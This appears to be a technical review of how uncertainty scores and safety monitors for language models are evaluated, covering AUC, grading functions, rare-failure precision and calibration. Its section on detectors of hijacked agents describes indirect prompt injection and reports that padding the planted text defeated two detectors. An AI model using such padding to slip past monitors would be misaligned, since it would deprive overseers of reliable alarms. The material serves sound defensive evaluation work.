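4. There is one way of weighting the thresholds that turns this average into AUC, apart from a constant factor and a change of direction. It weights each threshold by how often the detector gives that score.
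5. Different detectors distribute their scores differently, so AUC weights the cost ratios differently for each of them.

To illustrate step 5, suppose that 10% of the cases with a certain score are failures. Flagging ten of them catches one failure and raises nine false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. That score is therefore the best threshold when a miss is exactly nine times as bad. Now suppose detector A gives many cases a score at which half are failures, and detector B gives many cases a score at which a tenth are. A's AUC then puts a lot of weight on the assumption that the two mistakes are equally bad, and B's AUC on the assumption that a miss is nine times as bad. But how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm depends on the task, which is the same for both detectors. Hand compares this to measuring people's heights with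 a different ruler for each person.

Hand proposes a replacement, the H measure, which uses the same weighting of cost ratios for every detector. In his examples, AUC and the H measure sometimes rank two classifiers differently. The default weighting is highest where the two costs are equal, which would suit few safety monitors. Hand recommends that researchers who know something about the costs also use their own weighting.

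### The reply

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri accept the mathematics but point out that it doesn't affect the usual reading of AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen acceptable case. That probability means the same thing for every detector.

They also dispute step 1. Hand assumes that whoever uses the detector always finds the best threshold for the costs, and they consider this far too optimistic. Many users won't know how to find it, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. So they let the threshold and the cost ratio vary separately. The cost ratio is equally likely to take any value, when expressed as the cost of a miss divided by the sum of the two costs. The threshold is the score of a case picked at random.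 With equal numbers of failures and acceptable cases, the expected loss is then

expected loss = (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

The weighting of costs is now the same for every detector, and a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. An AUC of 0.75 gives a loss of 0.375. Even a perfect detector has a loss of 0.25, because the threshold is chosen at random. If the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen failure, for instance, the alarm misses about half of the failures.

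If one assumes the best thresholds, Flach and colleagues recommend the area under the cost curve as a simpler alternative to the H measure. The cost curve plots the smallest loss against a combination of the costs and the base rate.

The exchange established that AUC is a coherent measure of ranking, but that it represents expected damage only if the operator uses the score of a random case as the threshold. That amounts to choosing at random what share of cases to flag. Half of the time, the operator would flag more than half of all cases, which no team of human reviewers could handle. An operator who knows roughly how much damage a miss does and how many alarms the team can check has no reason to average over all the other possible shares.

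Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later extended the analysis to other ways of choosing a threshold. They advise applying the methods that fit what one knows about the conditions of use, then comparing the expected losses. This advice seems right for monitors too, and it makes AUC one option among several, suited to people who know very little about where a detector will run.

### Who decides which answers are wrong

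The calculation above assumed that the three failures and four acceptable cases were already labeled. When there are thousands of free-form answers, researchers usually label them with a program called a correctness function, which compares the model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset. Some correctness functions count shared words, some compare numerical representations of the two texts, and some use another language model to judge the answer.

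ROUGE-L is a popular word-counting function. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and then computes precision (the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer) and recall (its length divided by that of the reference). The F1 version combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and many studies accept an answer if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose the reference answer to the question about the bridge is "1931":

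| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The bridge opened to traffic in the spring of 1931 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |

All three answers give the right year, but F1 falls as they get longer, and only the first passes a threshold of 0.5. Recall is 1 for all three, but it would also be 1 for an answer that listed several years, such as "1913, 1930 or 1931".

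#### Random and systematic labelling errors

Whether wrong labels matter for a comparison depends on whether they have anything to do with the uncertainty scores. If they don't, they pull every AUC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. A formula derived by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, simplifies to

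measured AUC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but with enough data the better method still has the higher one.

AUC is insensitive to the base rate only if the labels are correct. Mislabeling distorts it much more when failures are rare. Suppose there are 20 failures among 1,000 cases and the program mislabels 10% of each group at random. It then labels 18 real failures and 98 acceptable cases as failures, so b is 0.16, and a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as about 0.55.

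Systematic grading errors can also change which method has the highest AUC. Sequence probability gives long answers a higher uncertainty, and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong. A long correct answer is then counted as an error that the method flagged, which inflates the measured AUC. If a grading program marked every long answer wrong and every short one right, a word count would have an AUC of 1.0 regardless of which answers were correct. Systematic errors can also make a method look worse than it is.

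#### The experiment on answer length

To find out how much this matters, Santilli and colleagues kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the correctness function. They used eight uncertainty methods, seven correctness functions, four sets of questions and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The prompt asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. As a control, they included two methods that measured only the length of the answer.

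The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function. The two length measures were competitive with real uncertainty methods under functions based on word overlap or text representations, but they came last when language models judged the answers.

Four people then labelled each of 450 answers by one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement one would expect by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They also measured how strongly each correctness function correlated with answer length:

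| Correctness function | Agreement with people (kappa) | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore (a small model trained to compare texts) | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

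The people agreed with each other at 0.83–0.86, so the two best functions matched human judgments about as well as another person did. At the customary threshold of 0.5, ROUGE-L F1 agreed with people no better than chance, because a full-sentence answer almost never reaches the threshold when the reference is a word or two. Some studies first show the model examples of short answers, which makes the threshold less harmful, so this result is close to a worst case for ROUGE-L.

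Among the uncertainty methods, sequence probability depended most on answer length, with an absolute correlation of 0.9. A probe can pick up this dependence from its training labels. A probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with length, while a probe of the same design trained on a judge's labels had none. The first probe had apparently learned to recognise long answers, which would raise its score on a test with ROUGE-L labels.

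Santilli and colleagues suggest that length may explain why an early version of the LM-Polygraph benchmark ranked sequence probability so highly. The later version by Vashurin and colleagues uses AlignScore, which should largely avoid this problem. The safety test by Tomani and colleagues is more exposed to it, because their keyword search for refusals would have marked a long, harmless answer as unsafe, and the answer's length would also have raised its uncertainty score.

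Length is the easiest shared cause to find, but there are others. An answer with unusual words may get a higher uncertainty and also overlap less with the reference. A judge can also share a bias with the uncertainty method, most obviously if both use the same language model. Xia and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge its own answers, which could favour methods in which the model assesses itself. Two such methods did best on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. But stated confidence was among the weaker methods on TriviaQA with the same judge, so any such bias wasn't strong enough to determine every comparison.

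### Choosing the labels to suit the method

A researcher could exploit all this to make a method look good. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, tested how much it could help. They ran 14 uncertainty scores on three sets of questions with models from several families. They counted how often each score ranked in the top three, first with the answers labelled by an average over many judges, and then with the correctness function under which that score did best.

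| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Perplexity goes from a weak performer to a leading method in almost half of the tests, although the method itself does not change. Some of the shares are sixteenths and others ninths, so the two columns may not cover the same tests. Answer length is among the top three in 31% of the tests even with the average of judges, so it seems to carry some real information about errors here, unlike in the experiment by Santilli and colleagues.

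This can happen by accident. Widely used implementations of two other word-overlap functions return zero for short texts, ROUGE-2 if either text has fewer than two words and BLEU if either has fewer than four. Most of the reference answers have only one or two words, so these functions mark many correct answers as wrong, and a researcher who takes them from a standard library may never notice.

Judges are better, but the same judge can give a different verdict when run again, and changing the prompt or the model changes more verdicts. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUC reached 0.04, a margin of error of about ±0.08. Many published differences are smaller than that, including the one between P(True) and sequence probability on Qwen3-4B in the benchmark by Ou and colleagues. The margin for the difference between two methods may be narrower than for each AUC, because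 both methods are scored against the same labels and share some of the noise.

#### The proposed remedies

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges with different models and prompts, computing an AUC from each judge's labels, and averaging the AUCs. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and going beyond about ten helps little. The judging for all their experiments cost about $40, so expense is a weak reason to use only one judge. Averaging removes the judges' individual biases, but not a bias they all share.

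Another remedy is to use tasks where a program can check the answer exactly. This was tried with programming problems that have unit tests and with writing tasks whose constraints a program can verify. In the writing tasks, a good answer may have nothing in common with the reference text, and most judges ranked the uncertainty methods quite differently from the exact check. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, came reasonably close. Agreement with people on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge will label other kinds of output well.

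Two further tests do not require judging the answers. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for questions that have no answer. The other shuffles a growing share of the words in a passage and checks whether uncertainty about the passage grows too. Both avoid the labelling problem by measuring something other than correctness, so a score could be very good at detecting scrambled text and still miss ordinary errors.

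Finally, they summarise the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a match between two methods, and the one with the higher AUC wins. A 400-point lead in rating means odds of about ten to one of winning a match. No method led on every kind of task, and simple ones were often competitive, especially outside question answering. Elo ratings make it harder to pick out a single favourable table, but they count an AUC lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.2, and a developer with a particular task needs the results for that task.

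### When the reference answer is wrong

No correctness function can make up for a bad reference answer. Santilli and colleagues told their human labellers to ignore what they knew and compare the answer only with the reference, so their labels would repeat any mistake in the reference.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious faults in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and the only accepted answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "wild cat". Another asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the accepted answers include several names for the county of Sutherland in Scotland. A third asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

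A model that confidently answers "wild cat" may thus be marked as confidently wrong. Such cases distort AUC most in tests of strong models. Suppose faulty references cause 20 correct answers in every 1,000 to be marked wrong, and a detector ranks real errors with an AUC of 0.80. Its AUC on the mislabeled answers is 0.5, since they are ordinary correct answers. If a weak model makes 300 real errors, the measured AUC is (300 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.5) / 320 = 0.78. If a strong model makes only 20, the measured AUC is 0.65, although the detector is just as good at finding real errors.

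Chauhan's detectors showed a drop of about this size on TriviaQA between Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. Faulty labels could explain the whole drop only if they were about as common as GPT-4o's real errors. We can't tell from the 15 questions whether they are that common, because Ielanskyi and colleagues picked those questions for being the most disputed.

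## False alarms and missed cases when failures are rare

The fourth premise, that a high AUC means a usable alarm, is weakest when failures are rare and the operator can handle only a few false alarms. Detectors with the same AUC can have opposite strengths, as two hypothetical examples show.

Detector A scores half of the failures above every acceptable case, and gives the other half the same distribution of scores as acceptable cases. Detector B scores half of the acceptable cases below every failure, and gives the other half the same distribution of scores as failures. Both have an AUC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because each ranks half of the pairs of a failure and an acceptable case correctly and the other half by chance. But at a false positive rate f, A catches a fraction 0.5 + 0.5f of the failures, while B catches 2f until f reaches 50%.

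| False positive rate | Failures caught by A | Failures caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

An uncertainty score would behave like A if half of a model's errors were obvious confabulations and the other half were confident errors that looked just like correct answers. It would behave like B if it could identify easy questions and nothing else. B is nearly useless as an alarm that wakes someone at night, but it would make a good first filter because it clears half of the acceptable cases without missing any failures. A slower, more expensive check then has to cover only about half of the cases. A can't be used this way, since catching every failure with A means flagging every case.

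### How many alarms are real

Real scores tend to spread out more smoothly than these. Suppose that the scores of acceptable cases and failures follow normal distributions with the same spread, but failures have a higher average. If the AUC is 0.95, the two averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate also happens to be 2.33 standard deviations above the average acceptable score, so it equals the average failure score, and the alarm catches 50% of failures. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 22%.

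Now suppose the model handles a million cases and one in 10,000 is a failure. At the first threshold, the alarm catches 50 of the 100 failures and also goes off for 9,999 acceptable cases, which is about 200 false alarms for each real one. The higher threshold reduces this to 45, but the alarm then misses 78 of the 100 failures. The same calculation for other AUCs gives:

| AUC | Failures caught at a 1% false positive rate | False alarms per failure caught | Failures caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | False alarms per failure caught |
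|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 780 | 3% | 350 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 330 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 200 | 22% | 45 |
| 0.99 | 83% | 120 | 58% | 17 |

The first row is close to the average AUC that Farquhar and colleagues found for semantic entropy. (They measured it on questions that the models often got wrong, where the base rate was far higher and false alarms were much less of a problem.)

The general formula is

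precision = base rate × true positive rate / [base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges this to show that at least half of the alarms are real only if the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate is at least (1 − base rate) / base rate. The minimum is 9 for a base rate of 10%, 49 for 2%, 99 for 1% and 9,999 for one failure in 10,000. The paper is about tools that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial, but the algebra applies to any alarm.

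An operator can usually increase the ratio by raising the threshold, but the alarm then misses more failures. In the example with an AUC of 0.95, the ratio is 50 at a 1% false positive rate and about 220 at 0.1%. Raising it to 9,999 would require a threshold so high that the alarm catches only about one failure in 190. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because Pollanen proves that any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the ratio at each threshold unchanged.

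Half is only a convenient benchmark. If a person spends a minute reading a log after each alarm, and the failure is a stolen database, 45 minutes of false alarms for each failure caught may be well worth it. If the alarm blocks a user's request, a 1% false positive rate means wrongly refusing about 10,000 people in a million.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Evaluation results for some agent monitors look quite different when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors of indirect prompt injection. In this attack, somebody plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that an agent reads through its tools. If the attack works, the agent starts to serve the attacker, which the detector is meant to detect from the trace, the record of the agent's tool calls.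 In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied that share.

They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic traces from five domains, including email, banking and coding. Their test pool had 831 hijacked and 825 harmless traces. For the detectors they trained, they set the threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked traces in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. Its own decision rule flags the whole trace if any step looks suspicious. The last two columns assume that 2% of sessions are attacks.

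| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (such as number of calls, length of tool outputs) | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
| Words in the full trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 1.000 | 15 |
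| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |

The second detector has a respectable AUC of 0.879, but it raises 12.2 false alerts for each real one. On the test pool itself, where half of the traces are attacks, its precision at the same threshold is about 80%. If only one session in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would be 0.4%.

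None of these is an uncertainty score for the agent's own answers, but the same arithmetic would apply to one. Calculating the precisions with the formula above means assuming that harmless sessions in real use get the same scores as those in the benchmark.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of harmless sessions. AgentDrift contains both ordinary harmless traces and "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The second detector flags 11.8% of the ordinary traces and 38.7% of the hard ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix of harmless cases matters as much as the attack rate. That seems a little strong, since raising the attack rate from 1% to 10% multiplies the detector's precision by about eight, while switching between the two extreme mixes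 changes it by a factor of three. Still, an operator who knows the attack rate but not the mix could misestimate precision by that factor of three.

#### On another benchmark

The detector that reads every word had an AUC of 0.999 and no false alarms, but it had learned patterns from how the benchmark was made. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless traces in the training data but in less than 5% of the hijacked ones.

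The researchers trained detectors on AgentDrift and then tested them on AgentDojo, a second benchmark with recorded runs of real models. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The word detector got 0.520 and flagged nothing at the threshold used on AgentDrift. When the researchers trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo, the AUCs were between 0.741 and 0.996, so AgentDojo isn't inherently harder. But it has its own shortcut, because five fixed strings of attack text appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that only looks for these strings has an AUC of 0.998.

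AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, with nearly identical AUCs of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Sonnet. Both versions catch about nine attacks in ten, but the Llama version's decision rule flags 17.3% of harmless runs and the Sonnet version's flags 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, their precisions are 0.096 and 0.320. The second figure is uncertain (the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.59), partly because AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless runs. But on AgentDrift, the Sonnet version raised more false alarms than the Llama version, so an operator couldn't assume it would raise fewer elsewhere.

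Unfamiliar tools can reverse the ranking of detectors even within one benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of AgentDrift's tools from the detectors at test time. With all names hidden, the AUC of the sequence detector fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and that of the detector using behaviour and tool counts fell from 0.879 to 0.787. The plain behaviour detector, which never used tool names, stayed at 0.830 and went from worst of the three to best. The order had begun to change by the time about half of the names were hidden. The main cause was that the training data contained no unknown tools. Hiding some names at random during training kept the sequence detector's AUC at 0.794 even with all names hidden at test time, and did not reduce its performance on familiar tools.

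An attacker may also be able to cause misses deliberately. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of attacks caught by the second detector from 77% to 3%, because it had learned that short tool outputs are suspicious. The sequence detector caught none. (The researchers only tested what padding does to the scores. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent.)

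### Reasoning before the verdict

Many newer monitors write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which tends to raise their accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) examines how this reasoning affects recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of failures a detector catches when its threshold lets it flag at most, say, 1% of acceptable cases.

The tests covered safety classifiers and hallucination detectors, which here judge whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document. Each model gave its verdict either directly or after reasoning. The score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Unsafe" (or "FAIL") when it had to write its verdict. Each cell in the table lists the number for direct verdicts first, then the number for verdicts after reasoning.

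| Detector | Accuracy | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 76.9% / 80.6% | 0.884 / 0.855 | 40.0% / 13.8% |
| Hallucination, Lynx-8B | 71.9% / 83.0% | 0.843 / 0.876 | 46.5% / 35.4% |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4% / 85.8% | 0.889 / 0.921 | 51.8% / 39.2% |
| Hallucination, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 81.4% / 85.0% | 0.888 / 0.917 | 51.3% / 35.0% |
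| Hallucination, K2-Think | 83.1% / 85.7% | 0.903 / 0.934 | 54.4% / 53.3% |

In the first row, accuracy is misleading. The mode with the higher AUC is the right choice there, although the AUC gap is only 0.03 while recall differs by a factor of almost three. In the other four rows, the mode with the higher AUC is the wrong choice for anyone who needs a 1% false positive rate, because the ROC curves cross. For QwQ-32B, the two modes have about the same recall at a 3% false positive rate, and reasoning has higher recall at 5%.

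#### Why reasoning hurts at the top

After reasoning, the fine-tuned safety classifier gives nearly every input a score below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without reasoning, many scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7, including those of many wrong verdicts. Chegini and colleagues tracked how the scores changed by cutting the reasoning off after each token and asking for a verdict. In one case, a zero-shot Llama model gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. The average probability across all false alarms also rose steadily. Some rise is inevitable because a case counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 0.5, but the average ended close to 1, which the definition doesn't require.

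At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier flags 15.3% of safe inputs and catches 76.9% of unsafe ones. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% requires a higher threshold that keeps only about a fifteenth of the false alarms. If the classifier ranked the flagged inputs at random, that threshold would also keep only a fifteenth of the real catches, or about 5% of all unsafe inputs. The classifier actually catches 13.8%, which is better than random, but not by much. Reasoning has made it more like detector B, which is good at clearing acceptable cases and poor at ranking the rest.

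The effect is most extreme on XSTest, a test set for exaggerated caution. At the default threshold, the reasoning classifier caught 97.4% of the unsafe replies. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught none, while the direct classifier caught 78.2%.

Reasoning does not always hurt recall. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. The 2026 version of *Reasoning's Razor*, published at the computational linguistics conference EACL, changed "can hurt recall" in its subtitle to "hurts recall", but the older wording fits the results better.

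#### Stated confidence at a strict threshold

The researchers also had QwQ-32B state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. On the safety datasets, these stated scores gave an average recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, at a 1% false positive rate. Token probabilities under the same prompt gave 30.6% and 16.8%. Without reasoning, recall from the stated scores was zero on five of the nine datasets.

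The two scores ranked the inputs in a similar order, with average correlations above 0.8, so the model's stated confidence was not arbitrary. Chegini and colleagues suggest that the problem is its coarseness. Models tend to give round numbers, and an operator can set the threshold only between the numbers a model uses. If 3% of safe inputs get the verdict "unsafe" with a confidence of 100, the operator can keep false alarms to 1% of safe inputs only by flagging nothing.

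Agreement scores could run into the same problem. When five sampled answers are grouped by meaning, only seven combinations of group sizes are possible, so the discrete version of semantic entropy has at most seven values. With ten answers, it has at most 42. If all five samples differ in meaning on more than 1% of the questions that the model gets right, any alarm based on five-sample semantic entropy will have a false positive rate above 1%. AUC wouldn't reveal this, because it counts each tie between a right and a wrong answer as half a correct ranking.

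#### Averaging the two scores

The best remedy they found is to run the model both with reasoning and with a direct verdict, then average the two scores. On CovidQA, this brought QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate to 79.2%, above either mode alone. On the safety datasets, the average usually matched the direct verdict's recall to within a point or two while keeping the higher accuracy of reasoning. With Qwen2.5-32B, however, averaging lowered recall from the direct verdict's 36.1% to 33.0%. Since the model has to write out the reasoning anyway, the direct verdict adds very little computation.

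A simpler remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the direct verdict still did better overall.

### Precision-recall curves

The usual advice for rare failures is to replace the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each threshold. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) support this advice with the example of an alarm that catches 60% of failures and has a false positive rate of 40%. When the share of failures in the data falls from a half to a quarter, the alarm's precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33, while both rates and even the accuracy stay the same. They argue that people looking at a ROC curve tend to overlook this drop, and that precision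 is easier to interpret than the other measures that change with the share of failures.

For a given base rate, points on the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve correspond one to one. The precision-recall curve therefore contains no extra information about the detector, but it shows the precision at that base rate, which readers would otherwise have to calculate from the ROC curve.

The area under this curve, or AUPRC, separates detectors A and B clearly when failures are rare. At a base rate of 1%, it is about 0.52 for A and 0.02 for B. On a test set that is half failures, it is 0.82 for A and 0.67 for B, which makes B look passable. Because a balanced test set can make a poor detector look useful, the evaluator has to recompute precision for the base rate expected in use, as Abbasi and colleagues do. Their detector with an AUC of 0.879 has an AUPRC of 0.523 if 10% of sessions are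 attacks and 0.232 if 2% are. Random scores have an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate, so 0.232 is still far better than chance.

#### The case against a general preference

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever failures are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, they prove that AUROC and AUPRC reward different improvements, and that this difference is not due to rarity itself.

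In order of score, the seven cases from the previous section are failure, acceptable, failure, acceptable, failure, acceptable, acceptable. An acceptable case sits directly above a failure in two places, and a developer might fix either one by swapping the pair.

| | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| After swapping the second and third cases | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| After swapping the fourth and fifth cases | 0.83 | 0.81 |

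AUPRC here is the average of the precisions at the three failures, which is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 for the original order. Both swaps change AUC by the same amount, but the one near the top changes AUPRC about twice as much, because AUPRC gives more weight to false alarms at thresholds where the detector flags few cases.

McDermott and colleagues recommend that weighting, which favours high-scoring mistakes, when false alarms do more harm than misses. When misses do more harm, they say an evaluation should favour failures with low scores, however rare failures are.

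A safety monitor's reviewers may have time to check only a few alarms, which is a reason to focus on the top of the ranking, as AUPRC does. But the monitor also needs to catch confident errors and deliberate cover-ups. These are the failures with the lowest uncertainty, and AUPRC rises least when they move up the ranking.

Selecting detectors by AUPRC can also improve the ranking in one group of cases while worsening it in another. McDermott and colleagues prove that if failures in one group are rare enough and the scores in that group are accurate probabilities, the single fix that raises AUPRC most will lie entirely within the other group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly picked whichever random change to the ranking raised AUPRC most. The ranking improved in the 5% group and got slightly worse in the 1% group, whereas picking by AUC improved both. Their examples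 are groups of people, but the theorem would also apply to an agent's coding and banking sessions. If hijacks are much rarer in banking, a developer who selects detectors by AUPRC may end up with one that works mainly on code.

AUC still doesn't show how many false alarms a detector will raise. But this argument means that the rarity of failures alone is not a good reason to rank detectors by AUPRC, and Abbasi and colleagues cite it as their reason for reporting both metrics.

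### Partial AUC and recall at one false positive rate

An operator who will never accept a false positive rate above 10% can ignore the ROC curve beyond that point. Partial AUC is the area under only the part that matters. Geneticists can often follow up only the top few candidates on a ranked list, so *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* (2011) uses the area between false positive rates of 0 and 0.1, divided by 0.1. This equals the average recall over that range, which is 0.525 for detector A and 0.10 for detector B.

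Readers used to ordinary AUCs may misjudge these numbers, because random scores get 0.05 here instead of 0.5. A correction by McClish, which *omicsNPC* (2016) applies to another problem in genetics, puts the measure back on the familiar scale:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (area − area for random scores) / (largest possible area − area for random scores)]

Random scores then get 0.5 and perfect scores get 1. Detector A keeps its 0.75 and B falls to 0.53.

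*A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (2020) proposes a version of partial AUC whose pieces add up to the full AUC. For each stretch of the curve, it averages the area under the stretch and the area to its right. By this measure, false positive rates up to 1% contribute 0.255 of A's total of 0.75 but only 0.01 of B's. This is useful for seeing how much each part of the curve contributes to the AUC, but an operator choosing between two alarms would learn more from their recalls.

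Every partial AUC requires a choice of range, and a researcher could choose one that favours a particular method. It also still averages over thresholds within that range. When the number of alarms reviewers can handle is known, recall at the corresponding false positive rate is easier to interpret and no harder to compute. However, it describes only one point. The ranking of two detectors might reverse between false positive rates of 1% and 3%, as it nearly does for the two modes of QwQ-32B, so it is safer to report recall at a few rates.

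All of these measures need far more acceptable cases than AUC does. With 400 acceptable cases, a 1% false positive rate means four false alarms, so one unusual case can noticeably move the threshold. Even a test with no false alarms may not show that the false positive rate is low enough. The word detector in the test by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 harmless traces, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, that would mean about 50 false alarms for each real one. To catch half of such attacks and have half of its alarms be correct, a detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 60,000 harmless sessions without a single false alarm.

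## Calibration and why AUC cannot show it

Someone who sees a suspicion score of 0.9 will probably read it as a 90% chance of failure. That reading is right if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of cases scored 0.9 fail, and likewise for every other score. AUC can't show whether scores are calibrated, because it depends only on their order.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and a detector assigns each of them one of three risks:

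| Estimated risk | Answers | Failures | Observed failure rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 5 points |
| 25% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 15 points |
| 75% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.09

Real scores take many values, so researchers sort the cases into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compare the average estimated risk in each bin with its failure rate. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.15 here). They note that this gap generally comes from a bin with only one or a few cases.

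The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable case. Lower scores are better. A failure with an estimated risk of 75% contributes 0.25², or about 0.06, and an acceptable case with the same estimate contributes 0.75², or about 0.56. The average over the 100 answers is 0.16.

Changing the estimates for the same 100 answers shows how little the three measures have to do with each other:

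| Estimated risks | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 25% and 75%, as above | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The same, divided by ten | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 26% for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.19 |
| The observed rates: 10%, 40% and 60% | 0.77 | 0 | 0.15 |

Dividing every risk by ten leaves the AUC at 0.77, but the new estimates imply about two failures in 100 answers, when there are 26. In the third row, every answer gets the base rate of 26% as its estimate. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, since 26% of the answers do fail, but every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5.

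The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so a poor score doesn't show which of the two is poor. The third row has a better Brier score than the second, although it is useless for choosing which answers to check.

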